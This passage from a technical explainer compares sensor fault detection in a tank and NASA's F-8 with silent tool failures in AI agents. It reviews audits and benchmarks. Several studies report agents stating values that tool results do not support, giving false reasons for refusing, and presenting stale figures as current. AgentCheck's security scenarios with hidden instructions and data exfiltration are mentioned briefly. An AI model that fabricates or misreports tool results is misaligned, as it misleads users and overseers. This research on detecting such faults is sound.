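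The most direct active response is to replace a faulty sensor's reading with an estimate. How long the controller can use the estimate depends on how fast its error grows. Suppose the tank's gauge has failed and the controller calculates the level from the mass balance alone. If the inflow meter reads 0.0005 m³/s too low, the estimate falls a further 0.0025 m below the true level with each reading. If the controller holds the estimated level at 1.50 m, the water reaches the rim, at 1.75 m, after 100 readings, or 17 minutes. Process noise adds an error with a standard deviation of 0.10 m over the same period, so the tank could overflow considerably sooner.

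The outflow law gives a level estimate whose error doesn't accumulate. The level is proportional to the square of the outflow, so a 5% error in the law's coefficient causes a level error of about 10%, or 0.15 m at a level of 1.50 m. The error stays at that size as long as the valve and the outflow meter work. Observer A combines the two estimates, using the mass balance for short-term changes and the outflow law to prevent long-term drift.

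Replacing a sensor's reading with an estimate uses up redundancy. Without the gauge, the tank still has the pump curve and observer A's residual, but a faulty outflow meter, a faulty valve and a leak would each trigger only observer A, so the computer could detect the next fault but often couldn't isolate it. The estimate also can't be used to check the relation that produced it. If the computer puts the level calculated from the outflow law back into R2, the residual is always zero.

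Reconfiguration means changing how the controller works, which can help when a better level estimate can't. If the valve sticks, for example, the controller can regulate the level with the pump alone. Another option is degraded operation, which means running with wider safety margins. Lowering the target level from 1.50 m to 1.20 m increases the distance to the rim from 0.25 m to 0.55 m, so the mass-balance estimate in the example could replace the level measurement for 37 minutes instead of 17. The last option is to stop the pump, which prevents an overflow without any level measurement. An aircraft in flight can't safely stop this way, so it needs enough redundancy to keep flying.

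Replacing the wrong component can be worse than replacing none. If a computer with only R1 to R3 identifies the outflow meter as faulty when the gauge reads 0.30 m too low, it keeps controlling the tank with the faulty gauge and the water overflows. When two components could still be at fault, the controller should choose a response that is safe in either case, such as stopping the pump.

### Sensor failures on the F-8

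NASA tested isolation and sensor removal on a modified F-8, a former Navy jet with digital fly-by-wire controls, in which computers and electrical signals connect the pilot to the control surfaces. *F-8 DFBW sensor failure identification using analytic redundancy* (Deckert, Desai and colleagues, 1977) outlined a system with two sensors of each type instead of the usual three. The full report, *Reliable Dual-Redundant Sensor Failure Detection and Identification* (Deckert, Desai and colleagues, 1978), explains that the third sensor is mainly for voting, where a calculated value can replace it, and that it improves performance little while all three sensors work.

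The system detects a fault by comparing the two sensors directly. Only then does it use the model to decide which one has failed, so the model has to be accurate for only a short time. The computer also runs the model-based tests periodically without an alarm, in case something such as heat has affected both sensors in the same way. It uses four kinds of relation:

- Rotation rates from the gyros must match the changes in the aircraft's measured attitude.
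- Measured accelerations must match the changes in airspeed.
- Measured accelerations must match the aerodynamic forces calculated from airspeed, angle of attack and control-surface positions.
- Vertical acceleration, integrated twice, must match the altimeter.

To decide between the two sensors, Deckert and colleagues used a sequential probability ratio test, which adds up evidence until it favours one hypothesis strongly enough. They combined it with a calculation of the worst error that the model and the healthy sensors could cause. Deckert (1983), in *Analytic Redundancy Management Mechanization and Flight Data Analysis*, describes the later flight version, which merges the two into one total for each suspect. If a fault of the chosen size would cause a positive residual μ, each reading r adds

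(μ/σ²)(μ/2 − r + E)

where σ² is the variance of the noise and E is the worst-case error. For most sensors, the computer declares a failure when the total falls to −9.2, a limit that corresponds to an error probability of 1 in 10,000. If E really covers all errors, a healthy sensor's residual never exceeds E, so its total only rises and the computer can't blame it. In return, a faulty sensor with residual μ lowers its total only if E is less than μ/2. When the possible model error is larger than that, the system makes no decision.

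In the 1978 simulations, the second sensor of each pair had a tolerable bias, and the researchers added an opposite bias to the first. The system correctly identified the faulty sensor every time. The table compares how long this took with the average times from the later flight tests, where software added larger biases to most of the sensors during steady flight.

| Sensor | Bias and identification time in simulation | Bias and average identification time in flight |
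|---|---|---|
| Roll rate gyro | 0.02 rad/s, 2.3 s | 0.13 rad/s, 0.5 s |
| Pitch rate gyro | 0.006 rad/s, 7.3 s | 0.053 rad/s, 0.9 s |
| Longitudinal accelerometer | 1.5 m/s², 14.5 s | 2.9 m/s², 7.3 s |
| Lateral accelerometer | 2.0 m/s², 1.3 s | 2.9 m/s², 0.3 s |
| Normal (vertical-axis) accelerometer | 1.5 m/s², 6.4 s | 2.9 m/s², 6.5 s |
| Angle-of-attack vane | 0.018 rad, 2.3 s | 0.053 rad, 0.5 s |
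| Mach meter | 0.10, 0.25 s | 0.075, 0.06 s |

A fault in the longitudinal accelerometer takes longer to identify because gusts also change the airspeed, and the test has to allow for them. Until the computer identifies the faulty sensor, it averages the two sensors' readings, which halves the error that reaches the controls. A separate check provisionally removes a sensor if its reading jumps by an implausible amount.

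Deckert and colleagues also added artificial failures to recordings from a real flight. The system produced no false detections or false identifications, but it couldn't identify every failure. When they set one yaw rate gyro's output to zero, the two gyros disagreed noticeably eight times. The system dismissed every disagreement as a false alarm because the aircraft's yaw rates were low and peaked while it was banked, when the system allowed for large errors in the heading measurement. The system also couldn't identify a fault in a normal accelerometer during a steep bank, because the fault then has less effect on the calculated vertical motion. The pilot would have had to level the wings before the system could identify it. In another test, they added a bias to a Mach meter just as the aircraft passed the speed of sound, when the readings of even working Mach meters jump. The residuals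 indicated the wrong meter, and only the allowance for worst-case errors kept the system from removing it.

The flight tests took place between 1979 and 1981 and included about nine hours of flying. During the tests, one of the two angle-of-attack vanes had a real failure. The new system identified the faulty vane 24 seconds before the aircraft's regular software detected a disagreement, and the regular software couldn't have determined which vane was at fault. On another occasion, a flight computer failed and all the signals it supplied jumped to their negative limits. The system isolated them all within 1.3 seconds.

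The most serious problem came from an error shared by both sensors of a pair. The system had difficulty isolating a simulated normal-accelerometer fault in tight turns, and Deckert traced this to the Mach meters, which both read 0.05 too low. They used the same pressure openings, so comparing them did not reveal the error. When Deckert removed the bias from the recorded data, the system isolated the fault well.

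Deckert also considered a simpler design that discards both sensors as soon as they disagree and uses a calculated value in their place. The calculation would then have to stay accurate for the rest of the mission, instead of only for the seconds between detection and isolation. Even the short-term relations required painstaking analysis of flight recordings. Deckert thought this work would be impractical for a fleet if engineers had to repeat it for each aircraft or replacement sensor.

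## How tools fail silently and what agents notice

A software tool can return wrong results in much the same ways as a faulty gauge. It can be off by a constant factor, change from one version to the next, repeat an old answer or return a single bad value. Researchers have begun to look for such faults in real tools, and to insert them into working tools to measure how often agents react.

### Sensor faults and their counterparts in tools

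For a tool, bias often means a wrong or missing unit. Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, found an example in Expression Atlas, a database of gene activity. Its API, which other programs use to query it, returns values without stating whether they are in TPM or FPKM, two ways of scaling the same counts. Within one sample the two units differ by a constant factor, so an agent that assumes the wrong one gets every value wrong by that factor, as it would if it confused two currencies. On a logarithmic scale the error is a constant offset, like that of the gauge that reads 0.30 m low.

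Software usually drifts in steps, one per release. InterPro, a database that classifies proteins, relies on InterProScan, and according to Singh and colleagues its API doesn't show whether version 5 or version 6 produced a result. An agent that compares results from before and after an upgrade could mistake a change caused by the new version for a difference between the proteins. A test that accumulates evidence, such as the tank's CUSUM, helps little here. The CUSUM needed about 13 readings to detect a drift, and an agent may call a particular tool only once or twice in a task.

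An out-of-date cached response is the counterpart of a stuck gauge. Mazumder and Lia (2026), in *AgentCheck*, simulated one by asking agents for India's most recent population figure and replacing the tool's answer of about 1.43 billion with the 2011 census figure of 1.21 billion. A stuck gauge can be detected because its readings stop fluctuating, but a repeated answer doesn't reveal a stale cache, since a healthy database also returns the same answer twice in a row. The only clue in the response was a field that gave the year.

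A spike is a single corrupted value. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) produced spikes by altering one tool result per task, for example by changing a number by 20–60%. At a water level of 1.50 m, even a 20% change would be 0.30 m, far outside the tank's gate. An agent usually has neither the prediction nor the standard deviation that such a gate needs.

One common tool fault with no close counterpart among sensors is the truncated result, which is correct but incomplete. EMDB, an archive of structures from electron microscopy, has more than 61,000 entries, but Singh and colleagues found that a search through the agent's tool returns at most 1,000. Checking each record would not reveal the fault, because every record is correct, but a count of exactly 1,000 suggests that some results may be missing.

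A tool can also fail silently by correctly answering the wrong query. Unlike a level gauge, which always measures its own tank, a search tool may answer a different question from the one the agent asked. ChIP-Atlas, a database of where proteins bind to DNA, returns similar matches instead of exact ones and treats the protein SMAD3 and its chemically modified form, phospho-SMAD3, as the same. The agent can also cause the mismatch. In one of Singh and colleagues' tests, an agent had to find clinical trials that had violated a US reporting law. It searched for "FDAAA 801 violations" instead of the correct term, "FDAAA 801", and got an empty result. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes agents that missed a spatial inconsistency and reported full confidence because a verification tool had approved the data after checking only the timing.

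### An audit of scientific tools

Most of these examples come from Singh and colleagues' audit of ToolUniverse, a platform that connects AI agents to scientific databases. The agent sends a request to a wrapper, a small program that translates it for the database's API, and the answer returns the same way. Information can get lost at each step.

For each database, a language model read the documentation, release notes and bug reports, looked for places where the website, the API and the wrapper disagreed, and wrote queries to test each suspected fault. An agent using Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite then ran the queries. Two of the researchers reviewed and repeated 198 test cases across 15 databases and confirmed 91 failures.

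The API caused 52 of these failures and the wrapper 25. Missing data or fields were the most common problem, with 38 occurrences, followed by problems with searching, filtering and ranking, with 20. For example, the API of the genome database BV-BRC returns measures of how complete and contaminated each genome is, but the wrapper drops them, so the agent can't distinguish a good genome from a poor one.

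The agent misinterpreted a result in only five cases. In one, ChIP-Atlas returned a score of 500, which the agent took for a raw count. According to the documentation, the score is −10 log₁₀(q), where q measures statistical significance, so 500 means q = 10⁻⁵⁰.

The researchers tested only suspected faults, so the 91 failures in 198 tests don't mean that 46% of tool calls fail. Singh and colleagues warn against treating the proportions as representative. Their definition of a silent failure is also broad. It includes functions that a website offers but its API lacks, even though the tool may return nothing false in those cases. The audit is good evidence that such faults exist in tools that scientists use, but it doesn't measure how often an agent will encounter one.

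Singh and colleagues also observed, though they did not measure it, that the agent generally reported failures such as a refused login but often did not mention that a result might be incomplete.

### The broken calculator

Research on whether language models notice silent tool faults goes back to *Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024), which starts from how people notice them. Someone who multiplies 120 by 131 on a calculator expects a result somewhat above 10,000 that ends in zero, and distrusts the calculator if it shows anything else.

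Sun and colleagues gave five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 300 arithmetic problems, each with a wrong answer from a calculator. The answer had a changed digit, extra or missing digits, or the wrong sign. The models often copied the wrong answer and made up a justification for it. Their accuracy was up to 47% lower than without a calculator.

With step-by-step reasoning, a short warning that the tool could be wrong raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 46% to 81%, but GPT-4's only from 86% to 89%. In a second test, the models only had to accept or reject the calculator's answers, half of which were correct. GPT-4 judged 92% of them correctly without any warning. Warnings made the smaller models reject many correct answers too, much as a narrower gate rejects more valid measurements.

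Whether the models rejected a result depended more on how many characters had changed than on the size of the numerical error. If the right answer is 123, then −123 is wrong by 246 but differs by one character, while 119 is wrong by 4 and differs by two. A threshold on the residual would flag −123 before 119, while a check that compares characters would do the opposite.

The study also tested two models on software for a simulated household robot, where errors occur naturally. The models had to judge whether an object detector had recognised the important objects and whether a planned movement was possible. The best F1 scores, which combine the share of errors found with the share of alarms that are correct, were 60 to 69 out of 100.

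All of these tests gave the model the tool's output and asked it to answer or judge a single problem. Later experiments have tested whether an agent notices faults in the middle of a longer task, when it has other things to do.

### Loud and quiet failures

Kraishan used 24 tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark whose tools run as simulated environments, such as a file system, a travel-booking service and a trading platform. Each task takes several rounds of instructions. Kraishan's software passed the agent's calls on to the tools and could inject one fault per trial:

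- a timeout
- a missing tool, which the software reports as unavailable
- a renamed parameter, which causes the tool to reject the call
- a silent corruption, which changes a number, drops an item from a list or replaces a field

The first three produce an error message. The corrupted result looks normal, and the environment behind it stays correct. The six models were three pairs from the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families, each with a reasoning model, which deliberates at length before it answers, and an ordinary one. Two runs of each combination, plus an additional experiment on one pair, made 1,920 trials. Kraishan excluded 226 trials in which the planned fault never occurred, mostly because the agent didn't call the affected tool.

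A separate language model read each tool call, its result and what the agent wrote next, and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. The model was not told whether there had been a fault. Its judgement matched Kraishan's in 86% of the 92 trials that both labelled.

| Condition | Agent treated the result as a problem | 95% interval | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 26.8% | 17.8–36.5% | 306 |
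| Silent corruption | 58.8% | 45.7–71.2% | 374 |
| All faults with an error message | 91.3% | 88.3–94.1% | 936 |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 86.3–95.4% | 284 |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 86.5–95.2% | 273 |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 88.0–94.5% | 379 |

Agents reacted almost equally often to the three faults with an error message, even though these faults require different responses. They reacted much less often to the corrupted values, at a rate only 32 percentage points higher than for correct results.

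The environments also produce genuine errors, such as a failed login or an insufficient balance. The 26.8% excludes these because it covers only trials in which the call succeeded. When a call in a fault-free trial returned a genuine error, agents acknowledged it 90% of the time. Some reactions to successful calls may still have been reasonable, for instance if a correct result showed that the agent's plan wouldn't work.

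As with the tank's gate, these reactions are less useful when faults are rare. Suppose 1% of tool results are silently wrong. Among 10,000 results, an agent with Kraishan's rates would react to about 59 of the 100 wrong ones and about 2,650 of the 9,900 correct ones, so only about 2% of its reactions would be to real faults. To raise that share to half, the agent would have to react to only about 0.6% of correct results instead of 26.8%.

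The 58.8% may also understate what agents can do. Some of the corrupted values were probably undetectable, like a leak in a tank without an outflow meter, because nothing the agent had seen contradicted them. Others were inconsistent with the context, such as a fuel level above the tank's capacity or a list that had shrunk since an earlier call.

Across 450 matched pairs of trials, the reasoning models treated the result as a problem 9.3 points less often than their ordinary counterparts, but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. The difference in noticing was largest for Qwen, at 16.6 points, and too small to be reliable for DeepSeek. Kraishan concludes that reasoning models act more and notice less. However, this measure of noticing depends on what the agent wrote after the result, so a model that spotted the problem while deliberating and changed course without mentioning it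 would count as not having noticed. Three pairs of models are also too few to generalize about reasoning models.

In the additional experiment, Kraishan told the two Claude models to check briefly after every tool call whether the result was what they expected. Detection rose by 0.6 points in the ordinary model and 2.5 points in the reasoning model, both well within the range of chance. Detection of corrupted values alone fell from 60.6% to 59.6%. This seems to contradict Sun and colleagues, who found that a warning helped a lot. Kraishan suggests that a general instruction may have less effect on a model that is carrying out a plan than on one that is judging a single output. The experiment tested only one sentence on one family of models, so another prompt might still work.

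Kraishan also compared the final state of each environment with that of a fault-free run by the same model. Two fault-free runs matched in 63.3% of cases. Runs with a silent corruption matched a fault-free run in 60.4% of cases, which is within normal variation, and runs with a missing tool matched in 39.9%. The silent corruption could still cause harm, because an agent can pass a wrong value on to the user without changing the environment.

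### Twelve faults in AgentCheck

Mazumder and Lia's AgentCheck is a program that developers can use to test their own agents. It runs an agent once with normal tools and records every response, then runs it again with one response altered. If the agent behaves differently, the developer can trace the difference to that fault. AgentCheck includes 120 scenarios, ten for each of twelve fault types in three groups:

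- **Tool execution:** timeouts, server errors, refused permissions, and renamed or missing fields.
- **Data quality:** outdated values, contradictions between two tools, answers to a different question, and empty results without an error message.
- **Security:** hidden instructions in a result or in a tool's description, fabricated facts, and instructions to send user data to an attacker.

An agent passes a data-quality scenario only if it points out the defect instead of treating the result as reliable. Mazumder and Lia tested four models. They ran one of them in two setups, and it got the same score in both for every group.

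| Model | Tool execution (of 40) | Data quality (of 40) | Security (of 40) | Total (of 120) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 39 | 29 | 37 | 105 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, either setup | 40 | 19 | 37 | 96 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 39 | 15 | 35 | 89 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26 | 13 | 38 | 77 |

Every model performed worst on the data quality group. In the India scenario, Llama and both Gemini setups presented the 2011 census figure as current. DeepSeek flagged the figure as old and added a newer estimate, and GPT-4.1 mini answered with the figure for 2024.

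The agents avoided repeating fabricated facts in 49 of 50 runs, even though these were also wrong content without an error message, so they don't accept everything a tool returns. Perhaps this exception arose because the fabrications contradicted what the models already knew, whereas an old census figure was once true.

Mazumder and Lia also tried several remedies on Llama, the weakest model. Automatically repeating failed calls raised its score on timeouts from 3 to 10 out of 10. It didn't help with outdated values, where the score went from 4 to 3, because there was no error to trigger a repeat. Small differences mean little with ten scenarios per fault. For example, without any remedy, Llama passed one of the ten wrong-question scenarios in the first comparison and three in the second.

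The researchers invented the data-quality scenarios, and Mazumder and Lia advise treating the findings on them as a hypothesis. The scores also cover only runs with a fault, so an agent that doubted every result would score well on data quality. All the models in these two experiments except DeepSeek V4 Pro came out in 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may notice more.

### What an error message changes

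In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) give the clearest comparison of tool failures with and without an error message. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for values it could get only from a tool, such as an account balance, and made sure the tool never returned a usable value. They counted a response as dishonest if it stated a value the tool's result didn't support, or if it refused to answer and gave a false reason.

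When the result carried the status "error", none of the responses were dishonest. When the status was "ok", the rate depended on what was in the place of the value:

| Content of the result | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|
| A placeholder such as "[REDACTED]" | 45.3% |
| Corrupted characters | 23.3% |
| Outdated or unavailable value | 18.6% |
| Missing field | 14.0% |
| Empty result | 8.1% |
| Response cut off before the value | 3.5% |

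The model did worst when something else appeared where the answer should have been, even though a person would see at once that "[REDACTED]" isn't a balance. In separate experiments with a wider range of faults, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, 2026) found that 6–26% of runs ended with a wrong answer stated as fact.

Unlike Kraishan, Sethi and colleagues found a prompt that worked. It required the model to write a status line before its answer, saying whether the retrieval was OK or had FAILED, and this reduced dishonest responses from 14.1% to 0.9%. Telling the model to verify the result, without requiring the status line, reduced them only to 6.5%. However, most of these results were visibly unusable, so the model could recognise the failure from the result alone. A balance that is wrong by 30% looks like any other balance, and the model would probably write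 OK. The benchmark also contains no usable results, so it can't measure how often the status line would lead a model to reject a good one.

In all these experiments, agents responded more reliably to an error message than to wrong content. An agent can recognise an error message without comparing it to anything, but it can recognise a plausible wrong value only if it has some idea of the right one. Kraishan did prompt the agent to make such a comparison, but only after the result had arrived, when the result itself can influence what seems plausible. The agent had never written down what it expected. Writing down an expected value before reading the result avoids this influence. In the India scenario, an agent that had first written down 1.43 billion would have found a residual of −0.22 billion, or 15%, even without an error message.

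## What can serve as the model of a tool

An agent can estimate India's population before calling a tool to look it up, because its language model has learned the approximate figure. For most tool calls, the expected result has to come from another source.

Suppose the correct result is x. The tool returns x + f, where f is the fault, and the prediction is x + e, where e is the prediction error. The residual is then

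r = (x + f) − (x + e) = f − e

The fault stands out only if the prediction is narrow (e is usually small compared with the faults that matter) and independent (e doesn't change along with f). If a single cause shifts both the result and the prediction by 50 units, the residual is zero.

An agent that manages a shop's stock can serve as an example similar to the tank. Yesterday the stock tool reported 480 units of a product. The shop has since received 120 and sold 95, so the tool should now report 505. The table lists five possible sources for such a prediction, from the strictest (a fixed rule) to the loosest (an informed guess).

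| Model of the tool | What goes in | Expected stock |
|---|---|---|
| Declared type and range | The tool's documentation | A whole number from 0 to 2,000, the storeroom's capacity |
| Postcondition of an action | The stock before the action, and the action | 600, immediately after the agent books in the 120 units |
| Relation among several results | Yesterday's stock, receipts and sales | 505 |
| Second source | Another record, or a count of the shelf | Whatever the other source gives |
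| Language world model | The agent's earlier calls and results, and the new call | A complete response, including a stock figure |

### Types, ranges and postconditions

Many tools come with a schema, a machine-readable description of the fields in a result and the type of each. A short program can check every result against the schema and catch a missing field, a negative stock level or text in place of a number. It would have caught Sethi and colleagues' "[REDACTED]" placeholder in any field that the schema declares as a number.

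This is the same as a limit check on the tank. The prediction is independent, because the documentation doesn't change with the stock, but its range is very wide. An old value of 480 is a whole number between 0 and 2,000, so it passes.

A postcondition is a statement that must be true after an action succeeds. If the stock is 480 and the agent books in a delivery of 120, the next reading should be 600. A reading of 480 means the booking failed or the tool returned an old value. A reading of 720 suggests the system booked the delivery twice, which can happen when a program repeats a request after a timeout.

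Postconditions give narrow predictions, but they apply only to actions that change something, and they can't show that the initial 480 was wrong. They also may not be independent of the tool. If the tool updates its cache before the database confirms the booking, the agent reads 600 even when the database has rejected the booking.

Some effects of an action appear only much later. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a deleted file. The delete command may print nothing, but a later attempt to read the file should produce an error. For such cases, the paper's system, Trace2Env, keeps a record of the current state, separate from the transcript of calls and results.

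Trace2Env also derives its rules from recordings of earlier tool use. A language model works out which fields each response contains, what each action changes and which constraints the state obeys. It compares successful calls with failed ones to find missing preconditions, and it narrows a rule when it finds a counterexample. Long and colleagues built the system to simulate environments that are no longer accessible, but a developer could use similar rules to check a live tool. The rules would have the same weakness as a relation learned from the tank's data. If no search in the recordings returned more than 1,000 entries, the system could learn that limit as normal behaviour.

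### The stock balance

The stock calculation is a parity relation among four results. If s(k) is the stock that the tool reports on day k, the residual is

r(k) = s(k) − s(k−1) − received(k) + sold(k)

which today equals s(k) − 505. The tank's relation contains measurement noise, but this one consists of whole numbers that should match exactly, so even a residual of 1 needs an explanation. The table shows some wrong answers that the relation exposes.

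| Tool reports | Residual | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| 480 | −25 | The tool returned yesterday's value |
| 600 | +95 | The system hasn't subtracted the sales |
| 385 | −120 | The system hasn't added the delivery |
| 410 | −95 | The system subtracted the sales twice |
| 625 | +120 | The system added the delivery twice |
| 101 | −404 | The tool counts boxes of five |

In four of these cases, the residual equals the delivery or the day's sales, which helps identify the cause. But the residual alone doesn't show which of the four results is wrong. If the sales tool returned only the first page of its list, with 60 of the 95 units, the agent would expect 540, and the correct answer, 505, would have a residual of −35.

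The relation can also fail when every tool works. If customers returned 12 units, the correct stock is 517 and the residual is +12, so the developer has to add terms for returns, transfers and damaged goods. If the shop sells three units after the agent reads the sales but before it reads the stock, the residual is −3. The agent can avoid this by requesting all the figures for the same moment, if the tools allow it.

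Suppose the shop sold 102 units, but the till failed to record a sale of 7. The sales tool returns 95. If the stock tool subtracts only recorded sales, it returns 505, and the residual is zero even though only 498 units are on the shelf.

The missing sale resembles a leak. The tank's mass balance can detect a leak because the gauge measures the water itself, but the stock tool calculates its figure from the same entries that the agent adds up. The stock balance can therefore check whether the software has processed its entries correctly, but not whether those entries match what is on the shelf.

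Other errors cancel too. If yesterday's figure was 20 too high and nobody has corrected it, today's is also 20 too high. If a clerk enters the delivery as 130 units instead of 120, both the tool's answer and the agent's prediction rise by 10. And if the agent uses the wrong product code in every query, the four numbers fit together but are for a different product.

### A second source

Counting the items on the shelf would reveal the missing sale, because the count would be 498 instead of 505. This is like checking a tank with a dipstick. Counting takes work, so a shop can do it only occasionally.

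The shop can use two other records to check part of the calculation with less work, though neither would help it find a theft. The supplier's delivery note should show 120 units, which would reveal the clerk's typing error. The payment company may have a record of the sale missing from the till, unless the customer paid in cash.

A second source can be as narrow as the tool itself and needs no model of how the stock changes, but it must measure the same thing as the tool. If the web shop leaves out 25 units that customers have reserved, it correctly shows 480 while the stock tool correctly reports 505.

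Independence is harder to establish, because tools with different names can use the same data. If the web shop and the stock tool both read the warehouse database, any error in it will appear in both results. The F-8's two Mach meters had the same problem. So a developer has to find out where each tool gets its data before treating agreement between the tools as evidence.

### Language world models

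Each check so far requires a rule, an equation or another source for the particular tool. A language world model is more general. It reads the agent's earlier calls and results together with the next call, and writes out the result that it expects:

ô(t+1) = F(c, o(0), …, o(t), a(0), …, a(t))

Here c is a description of the environment, the o's are the results so far, the a's are the agent's actions, including the next one, and F is the language model. In principle the model could predict an entire database response or terminal screen and so reveal any kind of fault, but its prediction may be wrong.

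*Qwen-AgentWorld* (Zuo, Xiao et al., June 2026) presents two models trained for this purpose on more than 10 million recorded interactions. They cover seven kinds of environment, including tool calls, web search and terminals. Its benchmark, AgentWorldBench, contains 2,170 results from real environments. GPT-5.2 compares each prediction with the real result and rates the prediction's format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality. The benchmark converts the average rating to a scale from 0 to 100.

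| Model | Tool responses | Search | Terminal | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-AgentWorld, larger version | 68.2 | 37.8 | 57.7 | 68.5 |
| The same base model without this training | 68.3 | 30.8 | 55.3 | 64.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.1 | 37.3 | 53.7 | 66.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.9 | 35.1 | 59.2 | 64.1 |

The special training improved the larger model's predictions of search results the most and made no difference to its predictions of tool responses. Search remained by far the hardest of these areas for every model. Zuo and colleagues attribute this to constantly changing web content and long chains of retrieved facts.

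The judge that assigns these scores requires an exact match only for content that is fully determined, such as the output of a calculation. For details that the model couldn't have known, such as the contents of a file that existed before the agent started, it accepts a plausible value, so the scores are not percentages of correct predictions. This is reasonable for a simulator, which is what Zuo and colleagues wanted, but a fault detector has to distinguish correct values from plausible but wrong ones. Factuality was also the weakest of the five ratings. In the smaller model, it rose only from 2.03 to 2.26 out of 5 during the last stage of training.

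Zuo and colleagues also wrote programs that check whether a prediction follows explicit instructions, reproduces errors and stays consistent with earlier changes. The researchers used cases where the history largely determines the result. GPT-5.4 passed 83% of these checks for tool responses, 67% for search and 68% for terminals. The larger Qwen-AgentWorld passed 72%, 59% and 63%.

An agent can also make the prediction itself. Zuo and colleagues searched an agent's reasoning on terminal tasks for predictions it stated before running a command. These agreed with the real output 69.9% of the time, and 78.3% of the time after world-model training. The figures cover only the steps where the agent chose to predict, which may have been the easier ones.

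### A stricter benchmark

*GLOBEBENCH* (Saban, Bannur and colleagues, October 2026) tests whether a predicted result is correct. Each action is carried out in a fixed copy of the software, and the outcome is compared with the prediction. A prediction fails if any value is wrong. The benchmark has 1,632 items, and the history in each is supposed to contain everything needed to work out the answer.

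GPT-6 Astra got 49.6% right and Grok 4.6, in second place, 28.1%. The smaller version of Qwen-AgentWorld got 14.5%, below most of the general-purpose models. The averages for all 20 models differ by domain:

| Domain | Average success |
|---|---|
| Text and board games | 27.8% |
| Business systems, mostly through tool calls | 25.5% |
| Code, including terminals and databases | about 16% |
| Customer-service dialogue | 11.8% |
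| Mathematics and science | 11.7% |

The figure for code is calculated from the other four and the overall average of 19.7%. These averages count about 3,700 refusals by four Claude models as failures. Safeguards against cyberattacks triggered nearly all of these refusals. Excluding refusals and empty answers, the overall average is 22.3%. The benchmark has no separate domain for web search.

More than half of the failed answers contained a wrong value. In one item, the result depended on a number that 49 earlier steps had set or changed but the history never showed. GPT-6 Astra correctly derived 89, while Grok 4.6 got 262 and then did the rest of the calculation correctly. A fault detector that relied on Grok's prediction would have raised a false alarm, as in a Kalman filter's lock-out.

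The benchmark is harder than ordinary tool use. More than half of its items are long audits, which ask for a large output that depends on events throughout a long history. An agent fails the item if it gets one value wrong. Average success was 43.5% on items where the action changes nothing, such as when an agent reads the stock. Success was 42.3% when the deciding event was at most 40 steps back, and 11.4% when it was further back. But this difference disappeared when Saban and colleagues compared items built from the same template, so the type of task may explain it better than the distance.

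Even so, an alarm on every mismatch would flag about half of the correct results in this benchmark, even with the best model.

### Predictions with a confidence score

Ko, Wang and colleagues (October 2026) limited the task to the output of machine learning programs in *MLE-WORLD*. They trained a small model, with 4 billion parameters, on about 497,000 logged runs from 17 competition tasks. Given a program's code, a list of the installed software, a description of the data and the time limit, it predicts what the program will print in the terminal. This includes any error message and the validation score, which measures how well the model the program trains performs.

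On 1,700 new programs for the same tasks, MLE-World's predictions matched the real terminal output in 77.9% of cases. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a much larger model without this training, managed 41.1%. Accuracy depended on how the program ended:

| Actual outcome | Programs | Correct terminal output |
|---|---|---|
| Finished without an error | 525 | 86.8% |
| Crashed | 1,094 | 76.0% |
| Timed out or interrupted | 81 | 46.1% |

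MLE-World recognised all 161 programs with a syntax error, because these errors are visible in the code. Timeouts were harder to predict because the model had to estimate the running time from the size of the data and the amount of training.

When a program reported a validation score, MLE-World's prediction was within 5% of it in 78.1% of cases. Much of this accuracy comes from knowing the task, since predicting a typical score for the task and the agent's current stage of work would have been right in 55.2% of cases. On three tasks outside its training data, MLE-World matched the terminal output for only 53.3% of programs.

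MLE-World also produces a confidence score. Before writing the output, it assigns a probability to each of 82 outcomes: a run without an error and 81 types of error. The confidence score is the highest of these probabilities. Ko and colleagues divided the 1,700 programs into five groups by confidence and found that MLE-World predicted the type of outcome, the terminal output and the validation score more accurately when its confidence was higher.

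This score serves a similar purpose to the innovation covariance S in a Kalman filter but is less informative, because it applies to the type of outcome and gives no range for a predicted number. Ko and colleagues used it to decide when an agent should actually run a program. The agent did so when confidence was low and otherwise usually relied on the prediction, which reduced the time spent on real runs by 30–40%. A fault detector could give more weight to a mismatch when confidence is high, although Ko and colleagues didn't test this.

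### When the prediction is too wide

An agent often calls a tool because it doesn't know the answer. Suppose the stock-keeping agent has no record of yesterday's stock, the delivery or the sales, and knows only that the shop usually has about 500 units, with a standard deviation of 100. Then only one of the six wrong answers in the stock table, 101, is more than three standard deviations from the expected value. The other five are within 1.25 standard deviations.

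GlobeBench provides little evidence about this situation, because its items are supposed to contain all the necessary information. AgentWorldBench's low search scores are more relevant, since an agent usually searches for facts it doesn't have.

A language world model's output may not show how uncertain the prediction is. If the model has to guess the stock, it may write 512, which looks as precise as the calculated 505. Leaving an unknown value open would be better. In one example from Zuo and colleagues, Qwen-AgentWorld identified the output of a random number generator as something it couldn't compute and predicted only its format. Trace2Env similarly treats anything missing from its record of the current state as unknown rather than absent.

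Even when the main value is unknown, other parts of a result may be predictable. An agent that asks for a current population figure can expect a recent year next to it. If the agent that searched for clinical trials with the wrong term had expected at least one result, the empty result would have made it suspicious, even without knowing which trials existed. When an agent can't predict any part of a result, it can skip the comparison, as some systems do for calls that only seek information.

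### When the prediction shares the fault

Language world models usually take the history as input, and it may contain earlier faulty results. Suppose the agent that got 6,100 September orders from an out-of-date database copy repeats the query. A language world model with the first answer in its input will probably predict 6,100 again, making the residual zero. The tank's filter absorbs a gauge offset in much the same way.

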